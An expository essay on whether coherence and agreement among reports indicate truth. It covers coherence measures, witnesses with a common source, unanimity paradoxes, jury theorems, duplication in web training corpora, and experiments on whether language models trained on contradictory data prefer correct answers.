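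- This chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday.
- This bird is black, it is a crow, and it has a lifelong mate.

The statements about the bird support one another, while the others are unrelated. Meijs and Douven assign probabilities that make the two sets equally likely to be entirely true before any reports. Even so, at some levels of reliability the unrelated statements are more likely to all be true after the reports. Meijs and Douven suggest instead comparing sets whose individual statements are equally probable. The more coherent set would then have the higher joint probability. They knew of no counterexample under this condition but had no general proof that none exists.

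It is possible to construct one. Suppose that each statement in the sets U and V has a probability of 0.3, and that the statements in each set are related to one another symmetrically:

| Set | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| V | 0.07 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

U is more coherent on both measures. Its Shogenji score is 3.7 and V's is 2.6, and its Glass–Olsson score is 0.25 and V's is 0.09. Any two statements in U support each other, while any two in V count slightly against each other. U is also more likely to be true when the witnesses have a credibility of 2, with a probability of 0.31 against V's 0.26. But when their credibility is 10, V is more likely to be true, with a probability of 0.91 against U's 0.77. In V it is impossible for exactly one statement to be false, which rules out the kind of mistake good witnesses are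 most likely to make. So the reversal can still happen when the individual statements are equally probable.

Someone could add another condition to exclude U and V. Schupbach had already pointed out in 2008 that Bovens and Hartmann's result is sensitive to the choice of conditions. But the more we hold equal, the less we learn about coherence from the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that this strategy could make coherence truth-conducive by definition. It would also be hard to apply to real reports, because we can rarely find two sets that match in every required respect.

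Meijs and Douven also suggest starting from people's judgments of coherence, which are often easier to make than judgments of probability. Sets of statements that people find coherent might tend to be true, given the kind of creatures we are and the world we live in. This is an empirical claim that the theorems cannot rule out, and Meijs and Douven leave open whether it is true.

### Coherence as a rule of thumb

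The theorems show that a more coherent set is not always more likely to be true, but it might be most of the time. Staffan Angere investigated this with computer simulations. In *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, Angere argues that coherence can be a fallible indication of probability, and shows that this holds for several measures of coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, on almost all the established measures, most cases of higher coherence are also cases of higher probability, though some measures do better than others.

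A rule that is usually right can be useful. But Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, also found that when very little was known, the measures he compared were about equally good, and one of them was simply the statements' prior probability. In that situation, scoring coherence works about as well as asking how probable the statements were before anyone reported them. The measures differed more as more information became available. A simulation's success rate also depends on how the programmer generates the cases, and there is no reason to expect the reports in a court case or a corpus to have the same mix of cases.

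Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, defends a weaker claim that doesn't involve comparing degrees of coherence. He argues that learning that someone's beliefs are coherent makes any given one of them more probable, with a few exceptions such as the belief that one's own beliefs are incoherent. If the belief is true, it is more likely that all the person's beliefs are true, and therefore consistent with one another. Coherence requires consistency, so the truth of the belief makes coherence more likely. Probabilistic support is symmetric, so coherence also makes the belief more likely to be true.

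This chain of support needs an extra condition, because support does not always carry over from one step to the next. Drawing a heart makes it more likely that the card is red, and a red card is more likely to be a diamond, but a heart cannot be a diamond. The extra condition also limits Roche's argument. The argument cannot apply to someone who formed beliefs without any connection to the facts, because those beliefs would be equally likely to cohere whether or not a given one was true, and Roche's conclusion would be false. Even where the argument applies, the increase in probability may be small, and Roche says he has not shown that coherent beliefs are probably true or that more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true.

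Hartmann and Trpin (2023) test how well coherence scores distinguish true sets of statements from false ones. They introduce a measure that divides the Glass–Olsson score by the score the same statements would have if they were independent. This incorporates the idea behind the Shogenji measure and gives a sensible answer in the Tweety case, where the score rises from 0.06 to 2.9 when Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin.

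The simulations create between 5 and 100 possible worlds with random probabilities and choose one as the actual world. They then generate sets of two to seven statements, each true in some worlds and false in others. Hartmann and Trpin compared the new measure with three others based on overlap, using a statistic that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. All four measures did better than chance, but their averages across all simulations reached only about 0.7. The new measure did about as well as the best of the others and was much easier to compute. For sets of two to four statements, the differences were not statistically significant.

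These results depend on the assumption that each statement has a piece of true evidence that makes it more probable. This resembles the requirement that each witness have some credibility. Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. The simulations give limited support to that claim, because they compare measures of coherence only with one another. They do suggest that coherence can help when the individual statements are already connected to the facts, but a large corpus also contains fiction and propaganda, where that connection may be missing.

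### What coherence can show about the witnesses

Coherence may be a better sign that the witnesses are reliable than that their reports are true. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that for some measures, including Shogenji's, a higher score implies a higher probability that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case. In the example with 4 and 10 suspects, if each witness starts with a 10% chance of knowing who is guilty, two matching accusations raise that chance to 13% with four suspects and 17% with ten. If the chance starts at 50%, it rises to 71% and 85%. The case with ten suspects has the higher Shogenji score, and its witnesses are more likely to be reliable after they agree, for any starting chance other than 0 or 1.

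Yet when the chance starts at 10%, the accusation is less likely to be true with ten suspects than with four. Guessers pick the guilty person more often from four suspects than from ten, so witnesses can be right without being reliable. This matters when we decide whom to trust on other questions, since a lucky guess is no reason to believe the same witness next time. However, Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that more coherent reports come from more reliable sources.

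Incoherence can also be a sign of error. Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated agents who treated a drop in coherence as a sign that some of their evidence might be faulty. This made their beliefs more accurate when the evidence was noisy, but tended to mislead them when it was systematically biased. Random errors are likely to conflict with an agent's other beliefs, so a drop in coherence helps expose them. But if most of the evidence is biased in the same direction, an accurate report may be what lowers coherence.

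## Witnesses who share a source

When three independent witnesses name the same one of 100 suspects, and each had only a 10% chance of knowing who did it, they are right with probability 0.95. Suppose, though, there is a 5% chance that they aren't independent, because they are all repeating a theory they heard from the same neighbor, who is exactly as reliable as any one of them would have been alone. In that case the neighbor is a common source, and their reports agree whether or not they are true.

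This small doubt removes most of the value of their agreement:

| Witnesses who name Smith | Guilt, if surely independent | Guilt, with a 5% chance of a common source | Chance by then that they share a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.997 |

The second accusation still makes Smith's guilt more probable, but the third makes it less so. Further accusations bring the probability back to what it would be with a single witness.

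### Why a third report can count against Smith

Let g be the probability that a witness names Smith if Smith is guilty (0.109), f the probability if Smith is innocent (0.009), and s the probability of a common source. Independent witnesses all name Smith with probability gⁿ or fⁿ, where n is the number of witnesses. Witnesses with a common source all name Smith whenever the source does, with probability g or f, however many of them there are. The likelihood ratio for n matching accusations is therefore:

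((1 − s)gⁿ + sg) / ((1 − s)fⁿ + sf)

For two witnesses and an s of 0.05, this is about 32, compared with 147 if they are certainly independent. As n grows, gⁿ and fⁿ shrink towards zero, which leaves g/f, the credibility of one witness.

In 10,000 crimes with two witnesses each, about 500 pairs share a source. These pairs always agree, but they are right only about 55 times. Of the 9,500 independent pairs, only about 189 agree, and 113 of those are right. With three witnesses per crime, the 500 groups that share a source still all agree, but only about 13 of the independent groups do, so nearly all the unanimous groups share a source.

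Once two witnesses have named Smith, a third will do so with probability 0.40 if Smith is guilty and 0.86 if Smith is innocent. The probability is higher if Smith is innocent because two witnesses are unlikely to accuse the same innocent person without copying, and a copier will name Smith again. The third report is therefore better evidence of copying than of guilt, and in this example it lowers the probability of guilt unless the chance of a common source is below about 1 in 900.

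A witness who disagrees can strengthen the case against Smith. If three witnesses name Smith and a fourth names Jones, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.94, compared with 0.11 if all four name Smith. The disagreement raises the probability because witnesses repeating one source would all have named the same person. A difference this large depends on the assumption that either all the witnesses copy one source or none do.

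Copying weakens evidence most where agreement would otherwise be most informative. In the yes-or-no question about whether the back door was locked, a 5% chance of a common source lowers the probability after three matching reports only from 0.65 to 0.63, because those witnesses often agreed by accident anyway. The effect is larger with more witnesses. After 15 matching reports, the same 5% chance lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55. For documents, a slight suspicion of copying therefore matters more when they agree on an exact date than when they agree on a true-or-false label.

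### The paradox of unanimity

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a related effect that arises when the process that produces the evidence occasionally fails. In one example, a Roman pot is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% of the time for Italian clay. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during production. These pots test positive 90% of the time, and half of them are British.

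At first, positive results make a British origin more likely. The probability peaks at about 0.95 after five positive tests, then falls to 0.90 after ten and 0.62 after 20. An ordinary British pot would very probably have failed at least one test by then, so a long run of positive results suggests an altered pot, whose results carry no information about its origin. The probability eventually returns to 0.5. In the example with 100 suspects, the probability stays slightly above its starting value because even a common source has some chance of knowing the culprit.

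The result depends on how the test fails. If 80% of the altered pots were British, the probability would settle at 0.8. If the test still worked on altered pots, but less well, the probability would fall for a while and then climb towards 1 as weak evidence accumulated.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups. In an experiment with a staged crime, 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit, so the model assumes that a witness identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.52. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still chose someone. Split evenly among six people, this gives an innocent suspect a 0.133 chance of being chosen. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If half of suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at 0.94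 after three unanimous identifications and falls to about 0.52 after 13. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

In *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the mathematics interesting but did not believe the claim about line-ups. He saw no data on real police line-ups in the paper and suspected that the result depended heavily on assuming independence. The 1% and the 0.9 are also assumptions, although Gunn and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher. The model treats witnesses in a fair line-up as independent, so ten of them would all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, which is why unanimity looks so suspicious. If some crimes happen in good light and every witness gets a clear view, correct unanimous identifications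 will be more common than the model predicts.

How suspicious we should be of unanimity depends on how often good witnesses disagree. If witnesses recognized a guilty suspect 95% of the time, ten unanimous identifications would give a 0.99 probability of guilt, even with the same 1% of biased line-ups. Likewise, it isn't suspicious that every atlas gives the same capital for France. It would be more suspicious if 50 accounts of a demonstration all put the crowd at 11,400, since people who estimate a crowd separately rarely get the same number.

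The effect is also less speculative when there are data on how often the process fails. Cryptographers check whether a number is prime with the Rabin–Miller test, which lets a composite number through with probability at most 1/4 per round. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the risk to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues use Google's data on memory errors to estimate a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that a stray error flips a particular bit in the program within a month. They assume that flipping this bit would make the program accept every composite number. More rounds cannot reduce the risk below that level, because every round runs on the same damaged program.

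They also cite a rule in the Talmud that a defendant must be acquitted if all the judges condemn him. Their model supports the rule for 23 judges and a small chance of a biased trial. A commenter on Gelman's post objected that people generally read the passage as a requirement to remain open to new evidence, which would make it a weaker precedent.

### Large juries with shared evidence

A court or a program might follow the majority instead of waiting for unanimity. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches 1, if each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority in a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a jury of 101 about 98% of the time.

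Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to one another have still heard the same testimony, so their votes are not independent in the sense the theorem needs. If that testimony is misleading, it will mislead many of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a later theorem that allows for this. It assumes that votes are independent once we fix everything that influences several jurors, and that helpful circumstances are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger juries still do better, but the probability that they are right no longer approaches 1. It approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side.

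Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of trials, where each juror is right with probability 0.7, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right with probability 0.3. A single juror is right 66% of the time, and a jury of 11 about 84% of the time. A jury of 101 is right about 90% of the time, and so is a jury of a million. If we treated the jurors as independent, we would expect 101 of them to be right about 99.95% of the time. Adding jurors reduces the effect of their individual errors, but when misleading evidence causes them to share an error, only new evidence can correct it.

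In another model from the entry, jurors sometimes copy an opinion leader. If each juror, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and the others copy the leader less than one time in six, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right, because the jurors who think for themselves can outvote a mistaken leader. With more copying than that, the majority of a very large jury follows the leader and is right 60% of the time.

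### Dependence that leaves support standing

The opinion-leader model shows that some copying can be harmless, and the same is true of the 100 suspects if witnesses copy separately. Suppose each witness after the first has a separate 5% chance of repeating the first accusation. Two matching accusations give a probability of 0.24, as before, but three now give 0.46, four give 0.69 and five give 0.85. Each new accusation raises the probability by less than an independent one would, but it still raises it because the later witnesses are unlikely all to have copied. When there was instead a 5% chance that all the witnesses shared a source, a third matching report lowered the probability.

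In *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, Wheeler and Scheines (2013) argue that we need to know what caused reports to agree before we can say how strongly their agreement supports a claim. In their example, the police suspect Mrs. White of murdering her employer, Dr. Black. Black had recently inherited a fortune, which gives White a motive, and a newspaper reports that Black is rich. These two pieces of evidence fit together well, but once the police know about the inheritance, the newspaper report adds nothing to the case. Miss Scarlett's testimony that White did it does add to the case, even if Scarlett is a poor witness and her testimony fits the inheritance no better than the newspaper report does. White's recent bankruptcy is unrelated to the inheritance, but the two facts together can support her guilt more than a coherent pair would.

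To measure what matters, Wheeler and Scheines use a quantity called focused correlation. It applies the Shogenji measure to the reports themselves, first on the assumption that the hypothesis is true and then without that assumption, and divides the first result by the second. For a hypothesis H and two reports, this works out as:

P(H | E₁, E₂) × P(H) / (P(H | E₁) × P(H | E₂))

They prove that if each report supports the hypothesis alone and this ratio is above 1, the reports also support it together. The result does not require independence, and one report may even have influenced the other. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since independent witnesses always have a ratio below 1 and still support what they say. Among pairs of equally strong reports, a higher ratio always means more support. Two witnesses who accuse Smith illustrate this:

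| How the reports are related | Focused correlation | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| The second always copies the first | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 5% chance of a common source | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Both know who did it or both are guessing | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The last row is Olsson's case of witnesses who are reliable or unreliable together, perhaps because they stood at the same window. So dependence can increase support as well as reduce it. Reports lose their value when something other than the truth makes them match.

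Focused correlation, however, has a serious practical limitation. If the strength of each report is fixed, the ratio is the final probability multiplied by a constant, so anyone who can calculate the ratio already knows that probability. The argument's advice to model how the reports came about is more useful. Wheeler and Scheines mostly consider pairs of reports and acknowledge that larger sets are harder to compare.

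Copying can also carry information if the copier is selective. Suppose an editor reprints 60% of the true stories that arrive and 40% of the false ones. A reprint is then evidence that the story is true, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, even though the editor has added no words. A second eyewitness would provide much stronger evidence.

### How independent are the documents on the web?

Much of the repetition in web corpora comes from the way people collect them, because a crawler that returns to an unchanged page saves the same text again. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset built from repeated crawls of German academic websites, began with 786 million extracted documents but only 111 million different texts. Since 32% of those texts appeared in at least two crawls, many of the extra copies are probably the same page saved again. Removing them loses nothing, because they are like one witness's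 statement written down seven times.

Republication by other sites is closer to the case of the neighbor's theory. After the *Olmo 3* team removed exact copies from its web collection, 23% of the remaining documents were near-copies, including pages that appear on several sites with only the headers or footers changed. This figure is only a rough indication of how common syndication is, because it also includes other kinds of near-copy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) lists news sites on which 94% to 100% of the pages in its dataset were near-duplicates.

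The rate of duplication varies widely between collections. In an Armenian web corpus, *From Zero to Hero* (2026) found that two programs marked 22% and 24% of documents for removal. One news outlet still supplied 17% of the documents in the released corpus. Those articles may all be different, but they come from one newsroom and may share its mistakes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, reports that only 0.225% of the text was removed as near-duplicates. Yet in a later check of sampled documents, about 6% had at least half their content elsewhere in the corpus.

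Machine-written text creates another kind of common source. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. The estimated share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. They also cite an audit of American newspapers from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9% of articles.

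Two pages by the same model can make the same false claim in different words, and different models sometimes make the same mistakes. The 24% figure includes pages on which a person supplied the facts and a model only improved the prose, so it is not an estimate of how many pages lack an independent source. It does mean that a new model trained on the current web will learn partly from what earlier models wrote, and that some of the agreement in its training data will be agreement among those models.

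### What removing duplicates can restore

Deduplication prevents a claim from gaining weight just because a crawler or a website repeated it. It also reduces memorization. In the 2021 study of deduplication, models trained on deduplicated text memorized about a tenth as much as a model trained on the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that such models still memorized passages that had appeared at least 408 times in the original data, probably because the software had missed some copies.

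Small changes in wording can hide a copy from deduplication programs. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into books, trained a language model on them, and tested how well they could tell from its predictions which passages it had seen. They used a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 for passages that appeared once and 0.90 for those that appeared ten times. It was still 0.87 when each copy had four tokens changed. Training combined the altered copies almost as if they were identical, even though many deduplication programs could miss them if the changes were evenly spread. In The Pile, a widely used training corpus, almost 30% of the duplicated passages the researchers collected also had a near-copy of this kind.

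A more aggressive program can compare meanings instead of words. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a collection of web pages about manufacturing that still contained many duplicates, although its source had already been deduplicated. Removing near-copies and then pages with similar meanings eliminated about 80% of the documents. But two engineers who independently measure the same property of an alloy may also write pages with similar meanings. A program that compares only the text cannot tell their pages from an original and a copy, so it may delete agreement that would have been good evidence.

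Some developers therefore use the number of copies instead of discarding it. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-copies, records the group's size, and uses that size to decide which documents to repeat in training. This improved the resulting models even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all. One explanation is that people prefer to copy text that is true, although they may also prefer text that is useful or well written. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, also gives more weight to documents with more copies, but it caps the weight of very large groups because they are probably spam or boilerplate.

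None of these methods can supply a second independent source for a claim that has only one. Even after a large reduction in copying, agreement may still be weak evidence. If deduplication cut the chance of a common source from 5% to 1% in the example with 100 suspects, two matching accusations would give a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.24. Three would give 0.21, so the third accusation would still lower the probability. To do better, a developer would need to know where each document's claims came from, and the text often doesn't include that information.

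## Language models trained on corpora that contradict themselves

Even a corpus with no copied documents would contain contradictions. If its documents split evenly and unpredictably between a right answer and a wrong one, a model minimizes its prediction loss by giving each answer a probability of one half. Real training stops short of the minimum, so a real model may lean one way. Krestnikov suggested that it leans toward whichever answers are easier to compress. Correct answers to mathematics problems all follow from a few rules, while careless mistakes have little in common, so a model would have to memorize the mistakes one by one. If this is right, the model favors correct answers only because the errors have no simple pattern, and it should learn errors that follow equally simple rules just as readily.

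The first version of Krestnikov's paper reported strong evidence for this idea. The revised version keeps a weaker form of the main result but withdraws much of the explanation, because the original measurement could indicate a preference for truth in a model that had none.

### Slips and rules

Krestnikov wrote a program that generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the main corpora, each problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so the correct solutions are no more frequent than the wrong ones and don't differ from them in style.

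One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and gets 2x + 15. In the corpus with random errors, the wrong solution contains a slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, and the wrong solution to the next problem contains a different one. In the corpus with coherent errors, the wrong solution always multiplies only the first term in the bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5. Anyone who noticed this rule could predict the wrong answer to every problem of the same type.

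Coherence here means that the answers follow predictable rules, even if those rules don't make sense together. In one condition, addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low. These rules contradict each other as arithmetic, but a small model still showed no preference for the correct answers, choosing them in 49% of comparisons.

### Winning every comparison without a preference

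Krestnikov originally measured preference by pair accuracy. Each problem comes with one correct and one wrong solution, and pair accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one.

If half the training answers to a problem are right and the rest are split evenly among five errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1. The right answer is therefore more probable than whichever error the test pairs it with. If this holds for every problem, the model's pair accuracy is 100%, even though it gives wrong answers as much total probability as right ones. With N possible wrong answers, each gets 0.5/N. When the errors follow a single rule, N is 1 and the two answers tie, so the test does not favor the right answer. Pair accuracy would therefore differ greatly between random and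 coherent errors even if models only copied frequencies.

The revised paper instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

summed share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N))

In the example this is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. When the corpus contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a model that copies their frequencies scores 50% however many different wrong answers there are, so 50% is the neutral value.

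### What remains of the preference

The two measures give very different pictures of the models trained on random errors:

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Summed share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's lead over the neutral value shrinks from 37 points to 9. Krestnikov found almost the same share, 59.4%, on a second corpus in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

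The low shares in the smaller models do not show a preference for false answers. To check the measure, Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong solutions, where the ideal score is 100%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%, but the 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1%. Very small models score lower because they have not learned the mathematics well enough to tell a correct solution from a nearly correct one.

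That weakness cannot explain a share above 50%, but explanations other than a preference for truth are possible. The summed share leaves out answers that are neither correct nor on the list of possible slips. If a model learned the slips less precisely than the correct answer, some of the slips' probability could go to unlisted answers, and the correct answer's share would rise. Imperfect training could also easily leave a lean of this size in place, because it raises the loss only slightly. Giving the correct side 59% on every problem would raise the average loss on the choice between the two sides from 0.693 to 0.710.

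Even when wrong solutions outnumber correct ones, the model favors correct solutions more than their frequency would predict. With two random wrong solutions for each correct one, a model that copied frequencies would score 33%, while the 86-million-parameter model scored 45%. With four, copying frequencies would give 20%, and the model scored 36%. Part of the difference comes from solution length. On problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long, the model scored 41% with two wrong solutions per correct one and 31% with four.

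Krestnikov found no preference for the truth when the false answers followed a coherent rule. The correct answers' share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which gives them an advantage because every extra token lowers a text's probability. The share was between 46.7% and 49.3% on problems with solutions of equal length.

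With a single false rule, the model usually prefers whichever system is more common in the text. When the false system made up 60% of the text, a 3.5-million-parameter model preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when it made up 80%, the model preferred it in 90%. Pair accuracy measures only which answer is more probable, so these figures do not show that the model exaggerates the majority. A model that copied the frequencies in the first corpus exactly would give the false answer a probability of 0.6 on every problem and so prefer it in 100% of pairs.

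### The compression hypothesis and its failed tests

Krestnikov's hypothesis comes from the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best account of some data is the one that allows the shortest total description. For a corpus with two systems of answers, the total has four parts:

total length = correct system + false system + which system produced each answer + the answers, given their systems

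If the false system contains several rules and the corpus picks one at random for each problem, the description must also record which rule was used. This takes log₂N bits per wrong answer, or 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. Krestnikov predicted that this extra cost would push models back toward the truth. The first version of the paper presented a sharp rise in pair accuracy between one false rule and two as its most revealing result. The summed share, measured on the same 3.5-million-parameter models, shows no such rise:

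| False rules | Pair accuracy | Summed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 85% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 38.7% |

The second rule had only split the wrong answers' half of the probability between two strings. The extra log₂N bits come from the same splitting. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one half and divides the rest equally among N wrong answers, it needs 1 bit to encode the correct answer and 1 + log₂N bits to encode any one of the wrong ones. The wrong answers together still have a probability of one half. Scattered errors do take longer to describe, as the hypothesis claimed, but it doesn't follow that a model will give them less probability as a group.

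Krestnikov then tested this more directly, using false systems at four levels of complexity. If needing a longer description puts a false system at a disadvantage, the share of correct answers should rise with each level. At 86 million parameters, the shares were instead 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%.

The first of those four numbers is an exception to the finding about coherent errors. The lowest level of the ladder is a single false rule, and models of every size preferred the truth to it, with shares between 55.6% and 63.0%. Length doesn't explain this, because the solutions were almost exactly equal in length. This rule may have been harder to learn than the correct one. It would therefore be too strong to say that every consistent false rule can match the truth.

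A third piece of evidence came from gzip, a file-compression program. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where the wrong solutions compressed less well than the correct ones. But four conditions had several false rules, and adding rules both made the wrong text more varied and inflated pair accuracy. When Krestnikov replaced pair accuracy with the summed share for the five conditions with one to ten rules, the correlation changed sign, though five conditions are too few to establish a reversal. The revised paper offers compression only as an interpretation of the remaining contrast.

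Compression has been more successful at explaining what neural networks learn in other settings. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network with little data relies on simple shortcuts. It adopts a more complex feature only when there is enough data that the feature's better predictions shorten the description of the data by more than the length of the feature's own description. On their partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from one feature to another in the predicted order. However, the features that compress the data best aren't necessarily the true ones, and the experiment didn't include competing true and false accounts of the same facts.

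### Errors a model can learn to predict

Above the first level of the ladder, a model could not predict which wrong answer a problem would get. In Krestnikov's next experiment, wrong answers followed a rule. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. In the easiest version, one digit in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn to predict the error. In harder versions, the offset depended on two or three digits.

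Krestnikov tested models with up to 3.08 billion parameters on the version in which one digit determined the error, and the summed share of the correct answers fell below 50%. When the error depended on more digits, it was harder for models with 418 and 474 million parameters to learn, and the share rose back to about 50%.

A second score measures how well the models learned the pattern by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of only the wrong answer the pattern selects. A model that copied frequencies and had learned the pattern completely would give the two answers equal probability and score 50%. If it had learned nothing about the pattern, it would spread the half of its probability that goes to wrong answers evenly over ten offsets and score 0.5/0.55, or 91%. The 3.08-billion-parameter model scored 64% on the one-digit version, so it had learned the pattern only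 in part. A 474-million-parameter model scored 65% with one digit, 89% with two and 92% with three.

Krestnikov takes this as a sign that learnability matters, rather than the length of the false system's description. Recording where each answer came from adds to the four-part total only if a model cannot infer the source from the problem. When the model can infer it, there is less pressure on it to favor the correct side.

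But even in the one-digit version, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer the pattern selected, so the experiment does not show that predictable errors make a model prefer falsehood. The share may have fallen below 50% because the models became less confident in the correct answer without adopting the false one. The corpora with predictable and random errors also contained different problems, so a model may have learned the multiplication better from one than from the other. The three-digit result fits the explanation imperfectly. The 474-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing about which offset to expect, yet its share returned only to about 50%, compared with 55% for random errors. The reason for this gap is unclear, because the two kinds of error also differ in other ways, including the number of possible wrong answers.

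### Names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov altered names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs to see whether the contrast extends beyond mathematics. In the coherent version, each item had the same substitute everywhere, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo." In the random version, each occurrence got a new substitute of the same type. Half of the training text was original and half was altered.

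Models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph to a randomly altered one in 70% to 72% of pairs. A model that copied frequencies would do so in nearly every pair, because a random substitution can produce many different paragraphs. The first version of the paper presented the result as evidence that the preference for truth carries over to natural language, but the revised version offers no interpretation of it.

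Krestnikov also tried to calculate the summed share, the measure that had corrected the mathematics results, on passages with only one name to replace, but it was uninformative here. Each passage had an average of 2,764 possible wrong names. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have scored close to 100%, but none scored above 6%, because the small probabilities of thousands of wrong names added up to far more than the probability of the right one.

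The coherent version is easier to interpret because each paragraph has only one altered counterpart. The models preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, which suggests they had no preference for the truth. So only one of the two contrasting results, the absence of a preference, has been reproduced in ordinary text.

### Majority voting as a rival account

A model that copies frequencies can still give mostly true answers, depending on how a program selects its output. Sampling at temperature 1 draws each answer with the probability the model assigns to it. Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always picks the most probable next token. In the earlier example with five slips, sampling at temperature 1 would give the right answer half the time, while greedy decoding would give it every time.

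Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) proved that low temperatures can make a model better than any of the people whose work it imitates. They trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) tested the same idea on facts. They gave fictional names to the entities in a network of facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were independently wrong about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding (temperature 0). At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

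About 20 of those experts give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer gets the most votes without a majority. This explains the high pair accuracy in Krestnikov's experiments without appealing to compression or a preference for truth. It may also explain why the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 53% of problems under greedy decoding, compared with 36% for those trained on coherent errors. Someone who sees only a model's most probable answer may not care whether the remaining probability went to the truth or to scattered mistakes.

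Voting does not explain why the summed share reached 59%, and it cannot remove a mistake that most sources share. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. They describe another way to overcome this, which works when people write more about subjects they understand. For two experts, they prove that a model can outperform both only if, on average, the expert who is likelier to write about a question is also likelier to answer it correctly. In their simulations, models could become highly accurate even when each expert knew only a small part of the whole. Their account implies that a popular myth is most likely to mislead a model when the people who know better rarely write about it.

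### From small models to large ones

Nobody seems to have repeated Krestnikov's experiments independently, and the positive result depends on more than model size. On problems outside the training data, models with 86 million parameters did not show it, and their share against random errors was 45.5%. Two larger models of almost the same size gave different results. One with 413 million parameters and GPT-2's design scored 51.2%, with one training run above the neutral range and the other inside it. One with 418 million parameters and a newer design, Qwen3, scored 56.8%. Krestnikov extended the experiment to 3.08 billion parameters, but trained those models only on synthetic mathematics and on less than half of the corpus.

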